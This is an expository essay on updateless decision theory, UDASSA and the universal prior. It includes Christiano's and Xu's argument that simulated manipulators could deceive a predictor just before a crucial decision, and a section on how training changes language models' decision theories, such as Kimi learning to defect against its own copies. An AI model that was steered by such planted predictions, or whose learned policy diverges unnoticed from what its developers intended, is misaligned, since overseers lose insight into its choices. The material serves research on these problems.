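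The same protection applies to infinite populations. The location weights within a universe can't add up to more than 1, so no universe can contribute more than its prior times the largest stake of any one instance. The 1,000 quadrillion happy days that Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal also become less tempting, because specifying one day among that many takes about 60 bits.

Below this limit, extra copies may still add weight, depending on how the program locates them. In the second version of the presumptuous philosopher, theories T3 and T4 describe universes of the same size, but observers are a trillion times denser under T4. If the program locates observers by their coordinates in space, an address takes the same number of bits under either theory, so T4's observers have a trillion times as much total weight. If it picks them from a numbered list of observers, each takes about 40 more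 bits to specify under T4, and the advantage disappears. Carlsmith notes that picking a random place behaves roughly like SIA, and picking a random observer roughly like SSA. UDASSA therefore limits how much weight extra observers can add, but does not settle the older dispute between SIA and SSA.

### Observers in conspicuous places

Some observers are much easier to locate than others. If it takes 10 bits to locate an observer in a conspicuous place and 40 bits to locate an ordinary one, the conspicuous observer has about a billion (2³⁰) times the weight.

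Suppose a policy harms the conspicuous observer by 1 and benefits each of a billion ordinary observers by 1. The loss has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, while the gains have a combined weight of 10⁹ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 0.00091. An agent that uses these weights rejects the policy. A trillion observers in an improbable universe no longer determine its choices, but it denies a billion people a benefit to spare one person an equally large loss, because that person is easier to find.

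Carlsmith doubts that being in a conspicuous place or time, such as next to the largest object in a region or at a moment whose date is a very round number, can affect who anyone is likely to be. In one example, a person wakes once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Carlsmith uses a toy machine whose programs are written in three symbols, so each extra symbol cuts a program's weight to a third. The number 2 is one digit longer than the number 1 in binary, so this weighting makes the person three times as likely to be in Room 1. The person would then value a deal that wins $30 in Room 1 and loses $70 in Room 2 at 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, even though accepting it in both rooms always loses $40 in total.

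The weights could instead express how much an agent cares about each observer. Dai wrote that he was still undecided between this reading and one on which the weights measure how much each observer exists. On the caring reading, the person who takes the deal does so because she cares more about the waking in Room 1, not because she is mistaken about the facts. Carlsmith finds this ethically dubious. He compares it to giving one person a lollipop instead of saving another's arm because the second person's room has a longer number.

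Some supporters hope that the same inequality will make the weight of Boltzmann brains negligible. Carlsmith compares a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal with another buried in a library of all possible books. A program can find the copy on the pedestal with a very short instruction, and an ordinary observer might likewise be far easier to find than her randomly formed duplicates. Each of the 10⁵⁰ duplicates in the earlier example would need about 166 bits just to distinguish it from the others. This is promising, but nobody has shown that the shortest instruction for locating an ordinary person is short enough for the argument to work.

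### Does a thicker computer count for more?

UDASSA also answers a problem about counting copies. Suppose a computer two atoms thick is simulating a person, and someone gradually splits it into two computers, each one atom thick. There were apparently one or two people before the split and two afterwards, but no single step seems to create a new person.

Christiano argues that the split leaves the total weight unchanged. A program can find the simulation in the thick computer by pointing to either of its two layers, so there are two descriptions. After the split there are still two of the same length, one for each thin computer. He regards this as an advantage, because nothing of moral importance then depends on exactly when one computer becomes two.

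But it also means that a simulation on the thick computer counts for twice as much as one on a thin computer. A simulated person would have reason to pay for a transfer to thicker hardware, even though she could never notice the difference. One of Dai's critics had conceded, in the earlier dispute over what a copied person should expect to see, that the answer might depend on the thickness of the silicon. Few people would find this result attractive.

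Carlsmith thinks Christiano accepts this result mainly because it avoids vagueness about something important, but he says philosophers already tolerate such vagueness elsewhere. He also questions whether the result follows. It does if programs locate simulations by pointing to atoms or regions of space, but thickness makes no difference if the shortest program instead locates a simulation by picking from a list of computers or causal structures.

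### Not knowing whom the prior favours

Carlsmith returns to this uncertainty about how programs locate observers throughout his critique. He imagines God tossing a coin and creating ten identical people if it lands heads or ninety if it lands tails. Their rooms have prime numbers on the doors and contain hats of different sizes, and on some of the hats pigeons sing songs that vary in popularity. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2, but to apply the universal prior, someone would have to know whether the shortest program locates people by primes, hats, pigeons or something else.

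Even the division into a universe and a location may be wrong. The shortest program might combine the two, for example by reusing the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates. Christiano told Carlsmith that he did not straightforwardly endorse the division.

Another problem is that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little for a predictor with plenty of data, because the data eventually outweighs the difference. It matters much more for comparisons between observers, because the conspicuous observer's billionfold advantage comes from a difference of only 30 bits, and another machine could cancel that advantage or give it to someone else.

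Carlsmith also asks why, if UDASSA is right, he is not a quark. A program that reads out a human being's experience seems to need something like the concept of an observer, which is hard to express in the language of physics. Picking out a particle should take far fewer bits. He concedes that SIA and SSA don't explain why anyone is an observer either, but neither is meant to derive people's expectations from a prior over all programs.

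An agent could respond by averaging over its guesses about which descriptions are short. If it has no idea which of ten people is easiest to locate, it should give them equal weight. But averaging doesn't help much once the agent suspects that a particular person is easier to locate. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain observer takes 10 bits to locate and a 99% chance that she takes 40, like everyone else. Her expected weight is still about ten million times anyone else's. Averaging also doesn't show how to compare universes with different numbers of people.

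Carlsmith concludes that people are close to clueless about what the universal prior implies for anthropic questions. He would not want anyone to make a high-impact decision because of UDASSA if that decision would look bad by ordinary standards. But he grants that UDASSA handles infinite populations better than SIA, at least in principle.

### Can someone manipulate the universal prior?

So far conspicuous places have mattered only by accident. In 2016 Christiano argued that intelligent beings might use them deliberately, to control what the universal prior predicts. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version of the argument, which has these steps:

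- Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
- Some of the beings there want to influence other universes, and have enough computing power to study them.
- They realise that programs which simulate their universe contribute to the universal prior, and they work out which places in it a short program would be most likely to read.
- They look for universes where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions, and write data at those places that matches what the decision-maker observes.
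- When their data has matched for long enough to carry much of the weight, they change it just before a crucial decision.

A program that predicts accurately and then deceives need not be longer than one that always predicts accurately. The deceptive program only simulates a universe whose inhabitants decide on their own to deceive, so it needs no instruction to deceive.

Xu estimates how long such a program would be using Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off by simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction about which cell to read might fit in 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By contrast, he thinks the data available to someone making an important decision with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information. An honest program must use some of its length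 to locate this decision-maker among everything else in her universe.

The manipulators can save part of that length by ignoring universes and decisions that don't interest them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the manipulators' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If these guesses are right, concentrating on these cases multiplies the manipulators' weight by between a billion and a trillion, saving 30 to 40 bits.

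### Objections to the argument

One critic argues that the manipulators could not know where to write. Nothing inside a simulated universe shows which of its features the program prints. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, another of the same length prints a 0 instead. Beings who build a beacon in a conspicuous place therefore can't do better, on average, than chance.

Christiano replies that an honest program faces a similar difficulty, because very few of the programs that simulate a universe print what one particular camera records. The manipulators can write to many places at once, and they only need a larger share of programs to print what they write than to print the camera's record. Even if a civilisation had only a 1% chance of making the attempt, that would add only about 7 bits to the description. The critic answers that these bits add up, since the manipulators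 have to make an unsupported guess at each stage. This part of the dispute depends on how many bits each guess adds, which neither side can calculate.

Another critic points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it exactly. The manipulators could study only people who use approximations. A good approximation would probably favour programs that run quickly, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. Defenders of the argument reply that practical methods don't always favour speed, and that theorists often learn about real methods by studying an idealised one. I still think the objection weakens the case for expecting such manipulation in a real system.

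Manipulators with different goals might also cancel one another out. Xu doubts this, because the simplest universe whose manipulators care about a given decision may have most of the weight. Even if a hundred universes had equal weight, the manipulators in each could agree to act with a probability of 1%, so that one group would usually get the decision it wanted.

Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument can be replaced by a more general one that doesn't depend on the universal prior. If so, choosing another prior would not necessarily remove the problem.

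### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He thought that if a sound method of reasoning implies that one may be in a simulation whose owners interfere, one should take that possibility seriously, and it makes little sense to call it an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he came to think the argument might work.

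He calls the decision-maker's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Dai had put the argument to him in terms of program length. A program for the real Predictoria must specify its laws of physics, its starting conditions and the location of the predictor's planet. A program for a simulated Predictoria must specify Adversaria's laws and starting conditions and the location of the simulation. If the two universes have the same laws and similarly simple starting conditions, the programs may be about equally long. Dai added that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations, which together would outweigh the original.

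The trillion simulations have this effect only if each is about as easy to locate as the original planet. If specifying one of them takes 40 extra bits, all of them together have about the same weight as the original planet. The comparison therefore depends mostly on which location is easier to describe.

Wyeth now thinks that Adversaria may have an advantage here. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the universe it is predicting. The data could come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a planet with intelligent life. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so a program that goes through Adversaria can leave out most of those bits. Wyeth considers this a flaw in the universal prior, since anyone predicting a universe from within it already knows that it contains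 a predictor.

He still has many reservations. Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes. Predictoria must be computable, yet its people must be able to reason about Adversaria. Only a limited number of crucial moments have short descriptions, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against this kind of simulation, although the threat could last for many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

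### What an updateless agent can do

A pure predictor has no defence against such manipulation, because it only reports probabilities. Suppose the manipulators' program and an honest one have matched the data equally well, but the manipulators' has 1,000 times the weight. The predictor will then give about 99.9% probability to whatever the manipulators write next.

An agent's choice also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it must decide whether to launch a rocket that would bring a gain of 100 in the real universe. In the simulations, the rocket explodes and the manipulators shut everything down a moment later. If the agent doesn't care what happens in those last moments, the simulations contribute nothing and it launches, however confidently the predictor forecasts an explosion. If the explosion counts as a loss of 1 in the simulations, they contribute −1,000 for every +100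 from the real universe, and the agent does not launch. A false forecast is therefore not enough to control the agent, and the manipulators must also make something it values depend on its choice.

An updateful agent with the same values would make the same choices in this example, despite being almost certain that it was in a simulation. The two agents differ when the manipulators' behaviour depends on the agent's policy. The manipulators have a reason to simulate an agent only if they expect it to give in. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay therefore suggested that the problem might lie more in decision theory than in the prior. An agent whose policy is to ignore the manipulators may never be worth simulating, and a UDT agent can take this into account when it compares policies.

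Another participant objected that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. To the agent, a manipulated belief looks like any other belief, so the agent can't simply decide to disregard it. This is a serious difficulty for UDT, because the agent has to use its prior to estimate how the manipulators would respond to a refusal. Refusing protects the agent only if that prior gives enough weight to manipulators who would give up, compared with those who would carry on.

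## Improbable worlds that reward or punish policies

The manipulators had to simulate an agent to influence it, but other universes could influence an updateless agent without containing any instance of it. They need only reward or punish the agent for what its policy would have it do elsewhere, as the tails universe does in counterfactual mugging.

### Lizard World

The standard example comes from Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the essay that also based counterfactual mugging on a digit of π. An agent lives on Earth, but its prior gave a 50% chance to its ending up in Lizard World instead. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful theory recommends. (They make an exception for the choice to please them, since doing something on Earth for a reward in Lizard World is itself updateless.)

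On Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. If Lizard World has a prior probability of q and the lizards pay R to agents that would refuse, a UDT agent refuses when

q × R > (1 − q) × $4,950.

If q is 1/2, any reward above $4,950 is enough, but if q is one in a million, it has to exceed about $4.95 billion. The formula doesn't include the agent's evidence that it lives on Earth.

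This agent refuses to pay, as an updateful agent would, but for an updateless reason. The same reasoning could lead to harm, because the inhabitants of some other improbable world could just as well reward agents for starving on Earth.

The formula for crowded universes left out such cases, because Lizard World contains no instances that make the agent's observation, and its lizards respond to the policy itself.

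### Heaven, hell and the usual remedies

A reader of Demski's essay objected that updateful agents have much the same problem. An agent might believe that a God who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski calls this the heaven-and-hell problem and agrees that it is real, but he thinks Lizard World is worse because the usual remedies don't work against it.

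Suppose eating an apple is worth 10, and the agent's prior gives a probability of 1/1,000 to each of two hypotheses. On the heaven hypothesis, apple-eaters lose a reward of 100,000. On the lizard hypothesis, lizards elsewhere withhold 100,000 from agents that would eat apples on Earth. The heaven hypothesis also predicts frequent small miracles, with only a one-in-a-million chance of seeing none by now. The agent is on Earth and has seen none.

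| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the agent's observations | Effect of eating | Contribution for an updateful agent | Contribution for a UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Earth | 0.998 | 1 | +10 | about +10 | about +10 |
| Heaven | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | −100,000 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Lizards | 0.001 | 0 | −100,000 | 0 | −100 |

The updateful agent eats the apple, but the lizards stop the UDT agent from eating it. Heaven alone wouldn't stop it, because the agent's response to seeing no miracles hardly ever matters there.

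If the heaven hypothesis predicted nothing unusual on Earth, evidence would not help either agent, and neither agent would eat. Demski mentions two other remedies for an updateful agent: a prior that favours simple hypotheses, which may give heaven very little weight, and trainers who correct the agent's estimates of how well its actions will turn out. He argues that neither helps much against lizards. Corrections on Earth leave the lizards' prior weight unchanged. Simplicity may not count against them, because lizards who judge behaviour in many universes can be described without singling out Earth.

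Demski adds that if utility is bounded, lizards who reward behaviour in many universes may have little left to offer for behaviour on Earth. But they could instead reward only a perfect record across all those universes, so a single apple on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

Demski's contrast is convincing about evidence but less convincing about simplicity, because a God who never intervenes need not be simpler or more complex than a race of lizards.

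Another reader expected lizards who reward apple-eating to cancel out those who punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often a broad prior would prevent learning, but he doubted that everything would cancel. In the example, the lizards who reward eating would need at least about 90% of the weight of those who punish it before the agent would eat.

### Muggers and anti-muggers

One critic used similar reasoning to argue that UDT doesn't recommend paying in counterfactual mugging after all. Before the agent hears of Omega, it has no reason to think Omega likelier than Nomega, a being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the two are equally probable, refusing is the better policy:

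| Possible world | Prior | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 1/4 | −$100 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 1/4 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Nomega | 1/2 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

The agent can't dismiss Nomega just because it has met Omega instead. It has also seen the coin land heads, and it pays Omega only because it ignores that fact when it chooses a policy. It needs a further reason to use one piece of evidence while ignoring the other.

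With these figures, paying is better only if Omega is at least about twice as probable as Nomega. A participant in *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?* agrees that the answer depends on this comparison, and says that an agent with a broad prior would pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. One argument for this is that a description of Nomega must include Omega's game as well as Nomega's own rule. If this takes 100 extra bits, a universal prior gives Nomega about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of Omega's weight. The argument is good against Nomega but weaker against Lizard World, because the lizards reward a general way of making decisions and their description need not mention Omega.

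Another reply is that a model should include only the situation described, just as analyses of Newcomb's problem leave out the chance that something falls on the boxes. If critics may add Nomega, defenders may add a being that pays $50,000 to everyone who pays Omega, and such additions could justify any answer to any thought experiment.

This is a sensible rule for analysing thought experiments, and it preserves the textbook answer. But the person who proposed it conceded that UDT gives no reason to forget the coin toss while remembering Omega. Analysts do this to make the problem tractable. A real agent with a broad prior might still refuse, especially since it would have thought meeting Omega very improbable. The less probable a situation is in the prior, the more easily rewards elsewhere outweigh what happens in it.

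### Measuring influence

Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, developed a way to measure how much such rewards can control an agent, in a series of essays on a version of the theory called UDT1.01. In the simplest case, the agent always chooses between actions 0 and 1 and then observes either 0 or 1. A history is the string of observations so far. Let π(h) be the probability that the policy takes action 1 after history h. Diffractor considers environments in which the probability of observing 1 after history b has the form

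c + Σ m(h) × π(h),

where the sum runs over all histories h, and c and the weights m(h) are fixed for each b. Each choice therefore adds its own separate amount to the probability.

The influence of h on b is the absolute value of m(h). An influence of 0.03 means that switching from action 0 to action 1 after h changes the probability of what follows b by three percentage points. History h can come later than b or belong to a branch where b never happens. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, the response to heads has an influence of 1 on whether the agent receives money after tails.

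Diffractor's rule of thumb compares a history's influence on the start of time with the probability of reaching that history. The agent mostly tries to make things go well in that history if the probability is larger, and at the start of time if the influence is larger.

Suppose lizards decide at the start whether to reward an agent, and each of its choices on 100 later occasions shifts the chance of a reward by one percentage point, so each occasion has an influence of 0.01. Suppose also that the reward is no larger than what is ordinarily at stake on each occasion. If the agent is certain to reach an occasion, the ordinary stakes count at least 100 times as much as the lizards' reward. If the occasion has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, the reward counts up to ten times as much as the ordinary stakes.

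Influences of this kind on any one result can't add up to more than 1, because the result's probability must stay between 0 and 1 whatever the policy. The agent puts the start of time first only at histories whose influence exceeds their probability, so the probabilities of those histories must add up to less than 1. Their sum is the number of times the agent expects to be in such a position, so under its prior it should expect to act for the sake of the start less than once. However, if it finds itself in a history that was very improbable under its prior, it could go on doing so indefinitely.

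The limit does not apply to lizards who demand a perfect record. If the chance of a reward is the product of the agent's probabilities of obeying on each of 100 occasions, the effect of each choice depends on the others. For an agent that otherwise always obeys, a 1% chance of disobeying on any one occasion lowers the chance of a reward by 1%. Every occasion therefore has an influence of 1, and the total is 100. The agent can keep following a bad policy however much it learns, because at every step it still believes that a single lapse would lose it the reward.

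Diffractor suggests ruling out such environments with a fairness condition that limits total influence. A weaker condition requires only that the ratio of influence to probability, averaged over the agent's history, tend to zero. The agent would then follow its early commitments in a shrinking share of its decisions. These conditions define precisely what it would mean to outgrow a bad policy, but a reasonable prior may not meet them. Demski imagines a critic objecting that a prior that limits such influence is a delusion unless reality limits it too.

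### Updating late

Another option is to change the decision theory. In Demski's example, Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging every week, based on the same coin toss, and a UDT agent pays every time. Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week, although he later said that the example mostly persuades those who already agree with him.

His condition of "Eventual Learning" lets an agent be updateless for a while. Let Pₙ be its prior updated on its first n observations. At time t the agent follows UDT using P_f(t), where f(t) can lag far behind t but must grow without limit. If the lag is a year, the agent pays Omega for a year and stops once its delayed probabilities include the result of the toss. It also stops obeying the lizards after a year on Earth. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest result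 is always too recent to be included.

But an agent that updates late still violates its original plan, and at the outset it would have preferred to bind itself to that plan. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also defines a stricter condition, Learning-UDT, under which the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal by every Pₙ, including the original prior P₀. Meeting this condition would avoid the conflict with the original plan, but Demski leaves open whether any prior broad enough to learn from can satisfy it.

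He also considers treating the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses. Suppose Omega will visit five times and the agent starts with $500. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If each branch would get nothing without a deal, the agent should pay twice:

| Times the agent pays | Money if heads | Money if tails | Product, in millions |
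|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on assuming that each branch gets nothing without a deal. If each could keep its $500, the heads branch would have no reason to agree to any payment. Demski admits that the mugged branch gains nothing from this bargain alone, and imagines the bargain as part of a larger one. He hopes a worked-out version would show that Lizard World is too greedy to deserve much weight in a fair prior.

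### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) that an agent should revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The agent asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of that possibility, and re-evaluates its commitments by that prior. Conditionalization, by contrast, only redistributes probability among hypotheses the agent already has.

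Suppose an agent has committed to paying Omega, then realises that Omega might be perverse and reward those who would refuse. It assigns this probability c in its revised prior, but keeps the coin at 1/2 even though it has seen heads. If a perverse Omega asks for the same $100 on heads and pays refusers $10,000 on tails, paying is worth $4,950 − $10,000c more than refusing, so the agent keeps its commitment if c is below 49.5%. An agent that also updated on the coin would refuse whatever c is.

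Being open-minded in this way doesn't by itself solve the problem of Lizard World, because an agent that has already thought of the lizards has nothing new to become aware of. But the agent can also revise its prior by reflecting on what makes a prior reasonable, which could lead it to give the lizards less weight. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the approach more broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

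There is no agreed rule for choosing the revised prior. When philosophers apply the usual arguments for conditionalization to new hypotheses, the arguments support several different rules, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an existing method for adding statistical hypotheses partway through learning loses the standard guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and they offer a forward-looking method that keeps a version of it.

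Demski defends open-mindedness with a thought experiment about building an AI. Suppose its designers know exactly what people value and only have to choose its prior. They would want it to use the human prior, which they don't know precisely. They have narrowed the options to two, and an AI that gives each equal weight forever could cause a catastrophe by the standards of the right one. They would want the AI to learn which is right and act on it. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. They might have a reason to obey the lizards under their current prior, but it is a good reason only if that prior is good.

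A reader replied that ordinary UDT can already learn in such cases, because its policy can depend on what it discovers. Demski answered with an example about values. An AI gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that rainbows are what matters and that puppies are, and it will find out which is true. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. The best policy depends on whether each hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would do in the world where the other is true:

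| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, the AI learns as its designers would want. In the second, it makes rainbows even after it discovers that puppies are what matters. Demski calls hypotheses like those in the second case "nosy neighbors". Some readers will think that making rainbows is correct if the prior includes such values. Demski answers that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning.

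His critic's main objection is that a rational agent would rewrite itself to prevent any departure from its original prior. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would keep their own decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched such results for several versions of UDT.

### Soto's objection

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't solve most of the problems people hope it will. He was responding to the idea that highly intelligent AI systems would avoid conflict simply by being updateless. In his view, any agent has to trade off the benefits of using information against the benefits of committing before it has that information.

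Suppose two agents can each be aggressive or yield. If both yield, each gets 5. If only one is aggressive, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both are aggressive, each loses 20. An agent that waits to see what the other does can avoid a clash, but an opponent that expects this will be aggressive and take the 10. So each agent has a reason to commit early. An agent that is 90% confident the other will yield expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from aggression and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from yielding. If both agents start with this prior and commit to aggression, each loses 20.

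Each agent has a trapped prior, one that leads it to adopt a policy that later evidence can't change. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self, which knows least, still has to decide which information may affect its later actions. In the example, the agents could see each other clearly and still clash.

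Soto concludes that an agent has no neutral point from which to choose how updateless to be. Suppose the agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use. Other agents can exploit it if that decision depends on what it has learned, and otherwise it is still relying on its original prior. Agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments, just as people with different ideas of fairness may fail to reach a deal. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and reliably avoid such failures.

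Soto doesn't think updating is always better, since an agent that always adapts to others may lose most of its resources to them. He regards open-minded updatelessness as a way to look for commitments that seem safe given present knowledge, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off. One defender replied that if an agent has specific reasons to expect others to punish open-mindedness, its revised prior will include those reasons, and it can stop being open-minded. Without such reasons, assuming that open-mindedness is harmful would be arbitrary.

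In the discussion of Demski's essay, Soto and Demski disagreed less about the trade-off than about what to study next. Demski thinks an agent can gain something from both approaches by paying Omega some of the time. Soto agrees that an agent can be updateless about some facts and not others, but insists that it can't have both benefits for the same fact. Soto would rather study the priors and environments that actual agents are likely to have than look for a general rule.

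Soto also asked why anyone should expect revising a prior to be safe, since a world could punish that as easily as anything else. Demski is willing to assume that no such world matters in order to get clean theoretical results, provided the theory still behaves fairly sanely if that assumption is false.

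## Updateless choice in AI systems that are trained and copied

UDT began as a design for an AI, and today's AI systems resemble the agents in its thought experiments in at least one way. A company can run thousands of copies of one language model at once, and a copy normally has no memory of what the others have seen or done. Two copies that receive the same text are two instances of one decision procedure. Whether the model chooses as UDT recommends still depends on how its developers train it and how it reasons afterwards.

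### How training scores a policy

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely it is to give each response to each input. A full set of parameters is therefore a policy, though a randomised one. In reinforcement learning, developers try the model on many episodes and adjust it to earn more reward. If episodes of type e come up with frequency P(e), and policy π earns an average reward of R(e, π) in them, the policy's overall score is

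J(π) = Σ P(e) × R(e, π).

A policy's average reward over training episodes has the same form as ex ante expected utility, with the frequency of each episode as the prior and reward as utility. A training method that compared whole policies by average reward and kept the best would select the policy UDT recommends for that prior.

Suppose developers build counterfactual mugging into training by flipping a coin in each episode. On heads, they ask the model for $100. On tails, they check whether the same parameters would pay on heads, and give the model $10,000 if so. A model that pays averages $4,950 per episode and a model that refuses averages nothing, so the score favours paying, even though paying never helps in the episode where it happens.

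The prior here covers far fewer situations than a list of all mathematical universes, because a situation that never comes up in training has no weight. Rare episodes can still dominate the score if their rewards are large enough. Developers can prevent this by capping rewards, which amounts to giving the agent a bounded utility.

A high score also does not show how the model reaches its answers. A model could learn to pay Omega without considering policies or priors, and it might behave quite differently in a situation that training did not cover.

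### Where learning departs from policy selection

Most training methods make a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward in an episode, rather than comparing whole policies. In the mugging, the model acts only on heads, where paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The $10,000 comes in episodes where the model took no action that the method could reinforce. The model therefore learns to refuse, which lowers its overall score. If the developers made each prediction by running the model, and credited that run with the $10,000, the model would learn to pay under the same method. This fits Taylor's theorem, which covers predictors that simulate the agent.

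In 2021, James Bell and co-authors studied value-based reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like environments. A value-based learner estimates the average reward that follows each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. Bell and co-authors proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one in which every action is best given that the agent follows that policy. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the learner can't settle on an optimal one, and in others it may never settle on any policy.

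Newcomb's problem shows how this happens. Suppose the predictor knows that the learner takes one box with probability p, but can't foresee the random draw behind each choice, so it fills the closed box with probability p. Taking one box then earns $1,000,000p on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more, so the learner drifts towards always taking both. It ends up earning $1,000 each time, although always taking one box would earn $1,000,000. If the predictor could foresee each draw, taking one box would earn $1,000,000 every time, and the learner would learn to take one box.

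A similar drift can occur when a language model trains against copies of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 played Prisoner's Dilemmas against its own copies. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The experimenters ran the model 16 times on each prompt, scored each run by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

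Suppose 12 of the 16 runs cooperate. Each of them averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15, or about 0.47, while each of the four that defect averages 12 × 2/15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training discourages cooperating and encourages defecting. The same happens in any group with both kinds of run. Yet a model earns 1 per game if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects. If the experimenters had rewarded each run with the total that it and its opponent earned, cooperating would have added 1 to the reward, and training would have favoured it.

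The effect spread from the model's choices to its stated opinions. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The number of answers agreeing that cooperating with a twin was irrational rose from 0 of 20 before training to 18 of 20 afterwards.

The experimenters designed the training to make this effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train released models this way. Ordinary training with several agents might exert similar pressure, but it would probably be weaker and less consistent, and other training might easily override it. The experiment shows that training can change a model's decision theory without anyone choosing the new one, but not how often this happens.

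### What tests of language models measure

DTBench, the main test of how language models reason about such problems, grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released in 2024. It now contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what EDT recommends in a given case, and have correct answers. Random guessing scores 40% on this part. The other 130 ask what the model itself would do or which arguments it accepts, and have no objectively correct answers.

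Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to side with EDT on the attitude questions. A 2026 comparison across developers found a correlation of about 0.8 overall, with 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Oesterheld's group tested whether more capable models are merely better at expressing a leaning that all models share. General capability still predicted a model's attitude after the group accounted for whether the model understood the particular scenario.

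Nobody has established the cause. People discussing the comparison suggested that developers train on text from LessWrong, where support for one-boxing is common, or that some models learn from other models' outputs. Someone also suggested multi-agent training, but the Kimi experiment shows that at least one form of it has the opposite effect. After that training, 24 of Kimi's answers on DTBench moved from EDT to CDT, and only 2 moved from CDT to EDT.

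Stated opinions are also sensitive to wording. Claude Fable 5 named FDT as its preferred theory in all 100 trials in the Kimi experiment. But in another user's informal test, a Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem until the user told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They put nine models into a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each setting. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

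To describe this behaviour, Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium in which an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b. If b is 0, the agent assumes that players choose independently, as is standard in game theory. If b is 1, the players choose the strategy that is best when everyone follows it. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, a cooperator expects 2(1 − b) from defecting and 1 from cooperating, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2.

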